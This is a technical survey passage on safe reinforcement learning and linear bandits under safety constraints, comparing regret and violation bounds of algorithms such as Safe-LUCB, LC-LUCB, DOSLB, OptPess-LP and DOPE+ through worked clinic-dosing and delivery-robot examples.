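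Because of these update rules, a policy that has only acted safely in training can be unsafe without the shield. If the robot's algorithm credits only executed actions, its estimate for full speed is still 8 after training, while its estimate for walking pace has settled at 6. Without the shield, the robot takes the ramp at full speed on its first trip. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, both estimates are 6 and the robot has no preference between the two speeds. A penalty for unsafe proposals lowers the estimate for full speed, but only in states where the robot has proposed it often enough. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training, whether or not they penalize unsafe proposals.

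Gradually removing the shield suits tasks in which a few failures are acceptable, and it requires a reward that penalizes failure enough that the agent learns to avoid it. In the earlier example with three routes, the bridge earns 10 a day and the unsafe shortcut over thin ice earns 12. Removing the shield would let the robot discover the bridge, but unless falling through the ice reduced its reward, it would learn to take the shortcut.

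## Learning which actions are safe in single-step decisions

An agent without an exact model has to learn which actions are safe while taking only those it can already show to be safe. Theorists best understand how this restriction affects regret in the case of bandits. Each decision in a bandit problem is a single step, so no action can lead to a doomed state, and the learner only has to work out which actions are within the limit.

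Suppose a clinic treats one patient a day with a mixture of two drugs. An action x is a pair of doses, (x₁, x₂). The average benefit of a mixture is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Its average side-effect score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, which must not exceed 1. The clinic does not know these four coefficients. It measures the benefit and side effects in each patient, and both vary at random.

This is a linear bandit with d = 2 dimensions, one for each drug. All mixtures share the same coefficients, so one patient's result also gives information about untried mixtures. The limit must hold in every round with high probability, but it applies to a mixture's average score, so individual patients may exceed it. Regret after T patients compares the learner with the best mixture whose true average score is at most 1.

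### Exploring first inside a known safe region

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis introduced an algorithm for such problems, Safe-LUCB, in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. It has three steps:

1. The learner starts with an upper bound on the size of the coefficients. If the vector (a₁, a₂) has length at most 5, then any pair of doses with length at most 0.2 has a score of at most 1. For the first T′ rounds, the learner picks doses at random from this region.
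2. The learner estimates the coefficients by least squares and surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid of plausible values. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has tested often. If patients have received a lot of the first drug and little of the second, the range for a₁ is narrow and the range for a₂ is wide.
3. The learner keeps only the actions that meet the limit for every plausible set of coefficients. From this certified set, it takes the action with the highest plausible reward, then updates the ellipsoid and repeats.

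The usual argument for optimism requires the learner's chosen action to always look at least as good as the best action. This holds without a safety rule, because the learner could have picked the best action. In Safe-LUCB, the best safe action may be outside the certified set, so the learner cannot always pick it. The paper calls the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

How fast this loss shrinks depends on the slack at the optimum. Suppose the best safe mixture has a true score of 0.9, so its slack is 0.1. The estimate of its score may be too high by half the width of the confidence interval, and the learner adds another half-width as a precaution. The learner can therefore certify the mixture as safe once the half-width is below 0.05. Half-widths shrink like 1/√T′, so this takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 exploratory rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. After that, Safe-LUCB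 performs like an ordinary optimistic algorithm, and its regret grows as √T.

With zero slack, the best safe mixture has a score of exactly 1, and any remaining uncertainty keeps it out of the certified set. The learner has to settle for something weaker in every round. The loss per round is proportional to 1/√T′, which adds up to T/√T′. Exploration itself costs about T′, so total regret is about

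T′ + T/√T′.

Over a million rounds, this total is about 33,000 if 1,000 of the rounds are exploratory, 20,000 if 10,000 are, and 103,000 if 100,000 are. The two terms are equal when T′ = T^(2/3), and with that choice the total also grows as T^(2/3). Regret of √T would be only 1,000 over the same million rounds.

The √T guarantee applies only if the slack is known in advance, because the choice of T′ depends on it. Otherwise the guarantee is T^(2/3). The paper also tests a version that estimates a lower bound on the slack as it explores and stops exploring early if that bound allows. In simulations, its regret approached that of a learner given the slack, but its worst-case guarantee is still T^(2/3).

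The favourable case, positive slack, is of limited use. When rewards and costs are linear and the set of possible actions is convex, positive slack means that something other than the safety rule limits the best action, such as the largest dose a patient can swallow. Removing the rule would therefore leave the best action and its reward unchanged.

An early method, from *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020), always operates in this favourable case. It requires the average reward to stay above a floor set below the reward of a known baseline, so the best action always exceeds the floor by a margin. The learner mixes the baseline with random exploratory actions, and the distance between the baseline and the floor limits how much it can explore. Its regret grows as √T log T.

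In the clinic, however, a higher dose of a useful drug usually brings more benefit until side effects reach the limit, so the best safe mixture then has zero slack. Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3) bound is an upper bound on its regret, so it does not rule out a better algorithm.

### Scaling an action back

Suppose the full dose of the most promising mixture has a worst plausible score of 1.25. The score is proportional to the dose, so 80% of the full dose has a worst plausible score of 1. The clinic can safely give this smaller dose, which provides 80% of the benefit. When more data lower the full dose's worst plausible score to 1.05, the clinic can give 95% of the full dose.

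If the worst plausible score is 1 + w, the learner plays a fraction 1/(1 + w) of the action and loses less than a fraction w of the reward. Suppose w = 2.5/√t after t rounds, so that it is 0.25 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 2,500. If the full mixture earns a reward of 1, the total loss is at most

2.5 × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 5√T.

Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even though the best action has no slack in the safety constraint. It is 500 over 10,000 rounds, or 5% of the reward, and 5,000 over a million rounds, or 0.5%.

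Trying 0.8 of a mixture still gives information about that mixture, with a slightly weaker signal, so each cautious round reduces uncertainty about the action that required caution. Safe-LUCB may spend its later rounds on other actions, so its proof relies on the exploration phase to limit uncertainty about the best action.

In d dimensions, the uncertainties of the actions a learner plays add up to at most about √(dT), whatever the sequence. The confidence sets add a factor of about √d, so the regret is of order d√T.

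Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh build the ROFUL algorithm on this idea in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*. The learner picks the action with the highest plausible reward among those that could plausibly be safe, then scales it down until it is certified safe, so it is optimistic only about the action's direction. When the known safe action is zero, ROFUL's regret is of order d√T/b, where b is the safety limit.

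*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) reaches the same rate with an algorithm, LC-LUCB, that doesn't scale any action. LC-LUCB picks only from the certified set, but it widens the confidence intervals for reward so that uncertain actions look more attractive. The proof that this widening is enough does use scaling.

Let s be the slack of the known safe action and Δ the amount by which its reward falls short of the best. Let w be the half-width of the cost interval for the best safe action. The worst plausible cost of that action is at most 2w above the limit. A mixture with a fraction s/(s + 2w) of the best action and the rest of the known safe action is therefore certified. Compared with the best action, it loses

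2wΔ/(s + 2w)

in reward. If the learner adds an extra kw to the plausible reward of the best action, the mixture's plausible reward rises by kws/(s + 2w). With k = 2Δ/s, this exactly makes up for the loss. Some certified action then always looks at least as good as the best safe action, and the usual argument for optimism applies.

The learner does not know Δ, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action. The regret of LC-LUCB is therefore of order

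(1 + (1 − r₀)/s) d√T.

This widening is fixed in advance for the worst case, while ROFUL's scaling depends on the current data. Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a generic algorithm that uses fixed widening, in 30 random trials per setting. ROFUL had lower average regret when the limit was between 0.25 and 1. With tighter limits, between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and ROFUL's results varied more.

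The improvement over Safe-LUCB also comes from better information. The learners in the two later papers measure the safety cost after each action. In Safe-LUCB's setting, the learner measures only the reward, but it can infer the cost from the reward because both depend on the same unknown coefficients.

Suppose the benefit is μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ but the side-effect score is μ₂x₁. Giving only the first drug reveals μ₁, but its side effects depend on μ₂, so a scaled-down dose provides no information about whether the full dose is safe. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their √T rate carries over to this problem only in special cases.

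### How much room the known safe action leaves

The s in LC-LUCB's bound measures how far the known safe action lies inside the limit, not how far the best action does. In the scaling example, the known safe action was a dose of zero, which scores 0 and has a slack of 1. If the clinic instead has to mix new treatments with an established one that scores 0.8, the slack is only 0.2. A new treatment with a worst plausible score of 1.25 can then make up at most 0.2/(1.25 − 0.8) = 44% of the mixture, instead of 80%.

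Pacchiano and colleagues prove that a small slack makes learning harder for every algorithm. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which regret is at least of order

max(d√T, (1 − r₀)/s²).

With a million rounds, d = 2 and r₀ = 0.5, the first term is 2,000. The second term exceeds it when s is below √(0.5/2,000), or about 0.016. Including the constants in the theorem raises this threshold to about 0.027.

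The square comes from the weak signal near the known safe action. With a slack of 0.016, the learner can at first add only enough of a new treatment to change the average score by about 0.016, while the random variation between patients stays the same size. Detecting such a change takes on the order of 1/0.016², or 3,900, patients. If the learner loses 0.5 of reward on each, it loses about 2,000 in total. With a slack of 0.001, it would need a million patients, so it might never get far from the established treatment.

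A wide gap remains between this lower bound and LC-LUCB's guarantee. In LC-LUCB's bound, a small slack makes the √T term many times larger. At a slack of 0.016, that bound is about 65,000, again ignoring constants. In the lower bound, the safety term doesn't grow with T, so a better algorithm might incur the extra regret from a small slack only once, at the beginning. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the squared slack in the lower bound is the best possible.

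*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that proofs of zero violation generally assume that the learner knows its slack. LC-LUCB does not need this knowledge if the learner first repeats the known safe action until it has a good estimate of that action's cost and reward. When the slack is small, these repetitions add regret of about (1 − r₀)/s², up to logarithms, which is the same order as the safety term in the lower bound.

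A different model of the noise removes the problem of weak signals. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies a single drug whose benefit, side effects and random variation all shrink in the same known proportion as the dose falls. A dose with a tenth of the effect also has a tenth of the variation, so the learner can multiply its measurement by ten and get the same information as from a full dose. A dose of zero is always safe, so the learner needs no other starting point, and its regret is of order d√T, where d is now the number of patient characteristics. But the assumption about the noise is strong, because the error of a blood test, for example, doesn't shrink with the dose.

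Dragazis and Pacchiano also use a stricter rule, under which each patient's actual score must stay within the limit with a chosen probability. Suppose a full dose has an average score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 1 and the required probability is 99%. A limit on the average score would allow the full dose. Their condition for guaranteeing the stricter rule allows only 83% of the full dose's effect, because it must hold for many distributions of random variation. If the variation is normally distributed, 94% would be safe. Regret doesn't include this difference, because it is measured against the best dose that meets their condition.

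Quantum computing can reduce, but not eliminate, the regret caused by a small slack. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) considers a learner whose measurements come from a simulation on a quantum computer. The learner can estimate an average to within ε in about 1/ε runs, instead of 1/ε². Regret then grows only as a power of log T, and every action is safe with high probability.

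They also prove that on some problems, even a learner that knows s exactly needs on the order of 1/s runs at the reward of the known safe action. For a slack of 0.01, that is about 100 runs, compared with 10,000 for ordinary measurements. A clinic treating real patients gets only ordinary measurements, so the √T lower bound still applies to it.

### Why separate actions defeat safe learning

Suppose the clinic has three sealed pills containing unrelated drugs and knows only that the first is safe. Giving the first pill reveals nothing about the other two, and the first patient to receive the second pill may already exceed the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no algorithm can solve this problem if every action must be safe.

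Linear bandits avoid this trap if the set of actions is star-convex around the known safe action, meaning it includes every point on the straight line between the safe action and any other action in the set. Every convex set that contains the safe action has this property, and so do some non-convex sets. For example, if the clinic can give either of two drugs in any dose but must never combine them, the possible actions form two lines that meet at zero.

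The learner needs both the lines, which let it start with a small amount of a new drug, and linearity, which lets it predict the effect of a larger amount. On the swaying bridge described earlier, the robot can increase its speed in small steps, but without linearity it can't use its measurements at low speeds to predict the danger at higher ones.

Sets of a limited number of lines also make the calculations easier. On each line, the highest plausible reward within the certified part is at one of that part's two ends, so LC-LUCB only has to check those points. Hutchinson and colleagues designed another algorithm for such sets, Safe-PE, which drops unpromising lines in phases. Its regret is of order √(dT)/b², which grows more slowly with d than ROFUL's, but ROFUL had lower regret in a simulation with ten lines.

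When actions share coefficients, the learner can sometimes do without the actions on the lines between them. If it always has some actions that it knows to be safe, and these cover every direction, it can estimate all the coefficients using only those actions. The paper on Safe-LUCB extends its √T result to this case, provided that the best safe action in each round has positive slack. If the rule limits only the expected cost of a random choice, choosing randomly among the available actions can replace the missing ones. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends this approach to longer tasks.

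Separate actions are much less of a problem when the learner can experiment without harm, for example on tissue samples. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies how many measurements a learner needs to find the best safe action if it may test unsafe ones. The learner can reject an action by showing either that it is unsafe or that a safe action is better, whichever is easier.

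Suppose one drug is 0.01 less beneficial than the best safe drug, but its side-effect score is 0.5 above the limit. Showing that it is less beneficial would take roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 measurements, but showing that it is unsafe would take only about 1/0.5² = 4. The final choice may still exceed the limit by up to a small tolerance that the designer sets.

### Allowing small violations

A learner that knows the best direction must still learn how far it can go. Suppose the clinic has one useful drug and wants the dose at which the average side-effect score is exactly 1. After t patients, its estimate of that dose is off by about 1/√t. Too low a dose loses benefit, and too high a dose exceeds the limit. In either case, the errors add up to about 2√T over T patients.

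In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) prove that for every algorithm, there is a problem on which either regret or total violation is at least of order √T, even though a learner that knew the safety limits could achieve logarithmic regret. A learner that allows no violations therefore has regret of at least order √T on some problem.

Their own algorithm, DOSLB, accepts more safety violations in exchange for lower regret. It takes the action with the highest plausible reward among all those that could plausibly be safe, without scaling it back, and it needs no known safe action. Under mild conditions its regret grows only as log² T, but its total violation grows as √T. If the clinic counts only the part of each violation above a small fixed tolerance, the total also grows as log² T.

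DOSLB's main practical problem is computing time. Its search for the best plausibly safe action is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces this search with random sampling. In each round, the learner draws a random vector scaled to its current uncertainty, adds it to the estimated reward coefficients, and subtracts it from the estimated cost coefficients. It then solves the problem as though these altered coefficients were correct.

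Using the same noise vector for the reward and constraint estimates gives the best safe action a constant chance of appearing both safe and at least as rewarding as it really is. With independent noise for each constraint, the known bounds grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

One version, S-COLTS, scales the chosen action back towards a known safe one and has no violations. Another, R-COLTS, draws several random vectors and uses the one with the highest predicted reward. It needs no known safe action but allows some violations. Both save computing time, but their regret bounds have an extra factor of √d.

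The table compares the methods, leaving out logarithmic factors (except for DOSLB) and constants that depend on the problem, including the slack.

| Algorithm | Needs a known safe action or region | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, known positive slack at the optimum | Yes | d√T | 0 |
| Safe-LUCB, zero slack at the optimum | Yes | dT^(2/3) | 0 |
| LC-LUCB and ROFUL | Yes | d√T | 0 |
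| S-COLTS | Yes | √(d³T) | 0 |
| R-COLTS | No | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |
| DOSLB | No | d² log² T | d√T |

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama give two reasons for accepting small violations. The body's response to a drug is gradual, so a score slightly above the limit is hardly worse than one slightly below it. The limit also applies to an average, so some patients exceed it even when the clinic follows the rule.

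However, the violations are largest at the start. In the one-drug example, if the clinic always errs on the high side by 1/√t, the average violation is 0.002 over a million patients but 0.19 over the first 100. At first, almost any mixture could plausibly be safe, so only limits known in advance, such as maximum doses from animal studies, protect the first patients.

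## Staying within an expected-cost budget in every episode

The clinic in the bandit examples treats each patient once, so a dose has no effect on later decisions. But a delivery robot's early turns determine which streets it reaches later, and it has to learn how the town works while keeping its trips safe. Most regret bounds for such tasks use an expected-cost budget. As *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out, this lets the robot offset a high-cost step with low-cost ones, while a limit on every step does not.

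### Finding the best safe policy with linear programming

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action in each state has a reward and a cost, which here is between 0 and 1. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over the H steps of an episode is at most the budget b.

Suppose half of the robot's trips go to a hilly district and half to a flat one. Driving fast earns an extra reward of 4 on a hilly trip and 1 on a flat trip. It causes 1 unit of brake wear on either, and the town limits average wear to 0.6 per trip. The best safe policy drives fast on every hilly trip, which uses 0.5 of the 0.6 budget, and on one in five flat trips, which uses the remaining 0.1. The average gain per trip is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1.

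Without a budget, an agent that knows the environment can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, note that this method does not work for problems with a budget. In the example, how often the robot may drive fast on a flat trip depends on what it would do on a hilly one, because the budget limits the average cost over both kinds of trip.

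Linear programming handles all the states together. Let xₕ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Theorists call these numbers state-action frequencies, or an occupancy measure. The program looks for the frequencies with the highest total reward, Σ xₕ(s, a)·rₕ(s, a), under four conditions:

- at step 1, the frequencies in each state add up to the probability of starting there;
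- at each later step, the frequencies in each state add up to the probability of arriving there from the step before;
- the total cost, Σ xₕ(s, a)·cₕ(s, a), is at most b;
- no frequency is negative.

To turn the solution into a policy, we divide each frequency by the total for its state. In the example, the robot is on the flat with probability 0.5, and it is both on the flat and driving fast with probability 0.1, so it drives fast on 0.1/0.5 = 20% of its visits to the flat. A town with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per trip needs 8,000 frequencies.

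Reward and cost are both linear in the frequencies, as they were in the doses of the two drugs. If the robot picks one of two policies at random before each trip, its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of the two policies' expected rewards and costs. Mixing in a known safe policy can therefore lower the expected cost, as scaling back a dose does.

However, the learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it does not know which frequencies it can achieve. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses frequencies that also include the next state. These determine the transition probabilities as well as the policy, so a learner can search over all plausible transition probabilities at once. This requires 800,000 frequencies for the small town.

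### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

Many algorithms, called primal-dual methods, avoid such large programs by giving cost a weight λ. In each episode the robot maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, which is an ordinary problem without a budget. The weight rises when the expected cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

Suppose a fast trip earns 10 with a cost of 2, a slow trip earns 6 with no cost, and the budget is 1. The best safe policy makes half of its trips fast and earns 8 on average. At a price of 1.95 per unit of cost, a fast trip is worth 10 − 3.9 = 6.1, so the robot drives fast. Suppose the price then changes by a tenth of the difference between the cost and the budget. It rises to 2.05, which makes a fast trip worth only 5.9. The robot drives slowly, the price falls back to 1.95, and the cycle repeats.

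The robot's average reward is 8 and its average cost is 1, so its regret and its summed violations both stay near zero. But it exceeds the budget by 1 on every second trip. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* traces the weakness of earlier guarantees to this kind of oscillation, in which the policies are good on average but no single policy needs to be good.

The paper therefore does not let good episodes offset bad ones when it totals lost reward or safety violations. By this measure, the robot in the example loses 2 in reward on every slow trip and exceeds the budget by 1 on every fast one, so both totals grow linearly.

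To stop the oscillation, the paper adds two terms to the problem. One favours more random policies, and the other pulls the price towards zero. The robot's choice then changes gradually with the price instead of flipping at 2, and the algorithm can settle on one policy.

These terms also shift the policy slightly. If both have weight τ, the expected cost at the solution is b + τλ. With τ = 0.01, the robot in the example makes 51% of its trips fast, and its expected cost is 1.02. A smaller weight reduces the excess τλ but makes the algorithm converge more slowly.

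The method was the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear regret and violation under this stricter measure. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give its rate as K^0.93 for both totals, so halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. They also list two later methods that reach √K for both but don't guarantee that the latest policy converges.

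OptCMDP, a linear-programming method from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, already had √K regret and √K violation, even when episodes under budget don't offset those over it. But it still exceeds the budget in some episodes because it uses optimistic cost estimates.

### No violation in any episode

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave the first algorithm with √K regret that, with high probability, keeps every episode within the budget when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner starts with a policy that is known to be safe and whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below b. Before each episode, the algorithm, OptPess-LP, takes these steps:

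1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It raises every estimated cost by a multiple of its uncertainty, and every estimated reward by a larger multiple.
3. It computes the known safe policy's cost from the raised estimates. If this is at least halfway from c₀ to b, the learner plays the safe policy again.
4. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b.

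The third step is necessary because the fourth may have no solution at first. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* explains how this differs from bandits, where the learner can always certify the action it knows to be safe. In a constrained MDP, the learner evaluates whole policies through an estimated model, and with little data even the safe policy appears to exceed the budget.

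OptPess-LP has to be very pessimistic because an error in the estimated transition probabilities can make it underestimate costs later in the trip. It therefore multiplies the uncertainty of each estimate by 1 + HS, which is 2,001 in the small town. After 10,000 visits to a state and action, the uncertainty is about 0.01, ignoring logarithms, so the algorithm still adds about 20 to the cost of a step that can cost at most 1.

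The extra reward in the second step has the same purpose as the wider reward intervals in LC-LUCB. It includes a term proportional to 1/(b − c₀), so it is larger when the known safe policy's expected cost, c₀, is close to the budget, b.

For b − c₀ of at most 1, the regret is of order

H³√(S³AK)/(b − c₀) + H⁵S³A/(b − c₀)²,

up to logarithms. The second part does not grow with K. It covers the early episodes in which the learner repeats the safe policy, each of which can lose up to H. For the small town with a slack of 1, it allows for 640 billion such trips. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the long run, but its constants are too large to predict how a real robot would perform.

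Later work reduced the pessimism. The DOPE algorithm (2022) multiplies the total error in the transition probabilities by 2H, because a wrong next state could change the remaining cost by up to H. Yu and colleagues observe that the remaining cost cannot vary this much at every step of an episode. Their algorithm, DOPE+, bounds the total variance over the episode, which replaces the factor 2H with 8√H and adds some smaller terms. The new factor is lower for episodes of more than 16 steps. The table shows the part of each bound that grows with K, omitting logarithmic factors.

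| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²√(S²AK) | H²√(S²AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(b − c₀) | 0 |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/(b − c₀) | 0 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK)/(b − c₀) | 0 |

In the small town, the regret bound for DOPE+ is about 45 times lower than the one for OptPess-LP. With a slack of 1, it is 4.5 times as high as the bound for OptCMDP, which allows violations. If the slack is a large share of H, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of about √S of the lower bound for learning without a budget, so avoiding violations has little effect on the rate.

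All of the zero-violation methods in the table need a known safe policy. Li and colleagues show that a learner given a strictly safe policy, but not that policy's cost, can still avoid all violations by estimating the cost cautiously. A learner given neither must first search for a safe policy, and its total violation stays below a constant.

### When the known policy is barely safe

The bounds in the table divide by the known safe policy's slack, so they are weak when that policy's expected cost is close to the limit. As with the clinic's established treatment, a known policy with less slack must make up a larger share of any safe mixture.

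However, the town may have much safer policies than the one the learner knows. The Slater constant ζ measures the slack of the safest policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) presents MA-OPS, an algorithm that looks for a safer starting point before it tries to earn reward. It searches optimistically for policies with a large slack and mixes each one with the known policy so that every episode stays safe. After about 1/((b − c₀)ζ) episodes, it has a policy with a slack of at least ζ/2, which it uses as its new baseline.

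Ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret is

√K/ζ + 1/((b − c₀)ζ).

With a million episodes, a slack of 0.01 and a Slater constant of 1, this bound is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. An algorithm whose regret is √K/(b − c₀) would have a bound of 100,000. A barely safe starting policy adds regret only once, at the beginning. A small Slater constant is worse because it enlarges the term that grows with the number of episodes.

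Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on K, ζ and the slack by more than logarithmic factors. Their result applies when rewards may change arbitrarily from episode to episode and the benchmark is the best fixed safe policy in hindsight. It does not rule out a better dependence when rewards come from a fixed distribution.

### The price of a safety margin

A learner that cannot measure costs exactly can stay within its budget b by aiming for a lower one, b − e. The Slater constant determines how much reward this can lose.

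Take the best safe policy, which costs at most b, and the safest policy, which costs b − ζ. Before each episode, choose the safest policy with probability w and the best safe policy otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is at most

(1 − w)b + w(b − ζ) = b − wζ.

With w = e/ζ, this equals b − e, so the mixture meets the tighter budget. Compared with the best safe policy, it loses w times the difference in reward between the two policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, that difference is at most H. The best policy under the tighter budget is at least as good as this mixture, so the margin loses at most

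eH/ζ

per episode. With H = 10, ζ = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the mixture uses the safest policy on 10% of trips and loses at most 1.

The argument can give the exact loss if we use the true difference in reward. In the example with fast and slow trips, the best safe policy earns 8 and the safest earns 6, a difference of 2, and ζ is 1. A margin of 0.1 therefore reduces the reward by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Under a budget of 0.9, the robot can make 45% of its trips fast and earns 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 7.8, which is 0.2 less than the best safe policy earns.

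### Why exact feasibility takes more data

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals for the policy a learner returns at the end of training. Both require a reward within ε of the best safe policy's. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy's cost to exceed the budget by up to ε, while strict feasibility requires it to stay within the budget.

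Without a budget, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. The same number of episodes lets a learner estimate costs to within about ε, which is enough for relaxed feasibility.

For strict feasibility, the learner needs a margin e at least as large as its error in estimating costs. But the margin can lose eH/ζ in reward, and this must not exceed ε. The margin, and so the error, can therefore be at most

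e = εζ/H.

The learner must estimate costs H/ζ times as accurately as before. Errors shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes:

(SAH³/ε²) × (H²/ζ²) = SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that an algorithm can reach both rates, up to logarithmic factors. For strict feasibility, they set the margin to εζ/(2H), which leaves half of ε for other errors. The table applies the formulas to a town with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per trip and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

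| Requirement | Factor | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | 1 | 40 million |
| Strict feasibility, ζ = 1 | 100 | 4 billion |
| Strict feasibility, ζ = 0.5 | 400 | 16 billion |

The relaxed rate does not depend on ζ because the algorithm solves the problem with a budget of b + ε/2, which always leaves some slack, however little the true budget leaves. The rate matches the lower bound for learning without a budget, so in the worst case, learning is no harder with a limit that the final policy may slightly exceed.

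The extra factor for strict feasibility is unavoidable. For discounted problems, Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Because 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length H, Liu, Li and Yang translate this result to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the episodic setting.

Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound is for a learner with a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The bound also applies to learning from real trips, which is harder. If an algorithm needed fewer real trips than the bound allows, it could run on simulated trips and violate the bound there.

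A learner with a simulator can test dangerous actions without harm, yet it still needs H²/ζ² times as much data for strict feasibility. The increase therefore comes from having to place the final policy just inside a limit that the learner can only estimate, not from cautious exploration.

Suppose slow trips cost 1 − ζ, fast trips cost 1 + ζ, and the budget is 1. The robot should make half of its trips fast. If both costs might be e higher than estimated, it must reduce the share of fast trips by e/(2ζ), so a small error forces a large change in behaviour when ζ is small.

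Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same pattern for tasks that run forever, where the goal is a high average reward per step. Requiring strict feasibility again multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ², and the lower bounds have the same form. There is no H² factor because the average reward per step ranges from 0 to 1, while the total reward over an episode ranges from 0 to H. A slack of ζ = 0.1 per step therefore multiplies the data by 100, as does a total slack of 1 over a ten-step trip.

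Strict feasibility in this sense applies only to the final policy. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all those it used in training. The expected cost of this random choice is the average of those policies' expected costs, so some of them may have exceeded the budget as long as others stayed far enough below it. If the policy used in every training episode must meet the budget, the learner needs a method like OptPess-LP or DOPE+.

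### Margins that shrink during learning

A margin can also protect a learner during training if it starts large and shrinks as data accumulate. For learners without a known safe policy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed a primal-dual method whose margin in episode k is roughly proportional to 1/√k. Over K episodes, the margins add up to roughly √K, enough to offset the total estimation error. This keeps the summed violation below a constant, but only if safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in the sum.

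Zuo, Wang and He add a shrinking margin to the approach from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They call the result FlexDOME, and they bound what the margin does in each episode. Let E be the distance between the current policy and the one the algorithm is heading for, measured by its effect on reward or cost. Once the margin e is small enough, the two bounds are

- reward shortfall: at most E + (H log A)τ + eH/ζ;
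- violation: at most E + 4Hτ/ζ − e, or zero if this is negative.

The last term of the first bound accounts for the reward lost because of the margin from the mixing argument. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, raising the margin by 0.01 lowers the bound on violation by 0.01 and raises the bound on lost reward by 0.1.

To prevent violations without relying on cancellation, the margin must exceed the other errors in each episode separately. In Zuo and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the slowest of these errors shrinks like t^(−1/6), where t is the number of the episode. The margin shrinks at the same rate, with a large enough constant to stay above the error. Total violation then grows at most logarithmically, but the margins lose reward in proportion to

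1 + 2^(−1/6) + … + K^(−1/6), which is about 1.2 K^(5/6).

Over a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. The K^(5/6) rate is the best Zuo and colleagues can get from their framework, but they do not prove that every method must lose this much.

The near-constant limit on violation can be high. At first the margin may exceed ζ, and if it does, no policy can meet the tightened budget. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of this period.

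In experiments on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero while those of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. When the safety limit was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the better of the two. But the experiments used the theoretical margin multiplied by 0.00001, because the full margin was too conservative. They therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin but do not test the margin the theorem requires.

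Wendl and colleagues also tested the effect of caution in practice by varying the pessimism of their algorithm on a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright. With more pessimism, the agent consistently met its safety constraints without losing much reward. The strength of its optimism mattered more. With too little optimism, the agent failed to expand the region it knew to be safe, and with too much, it spent too long exploring. The strength of optimism made less difference in longer runs.

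### Stitching together exploration from several episodes

A learner can also divide each episode between an exploring policy and a cautious one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) do this in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, where they limit how much reward exploration may lose in each episode, rather than a separate safety cost. They measure the loss against a baseline policy that the learner updates from all its data. This limit protects individual patients or passengers if the reward reflects the harm to them.

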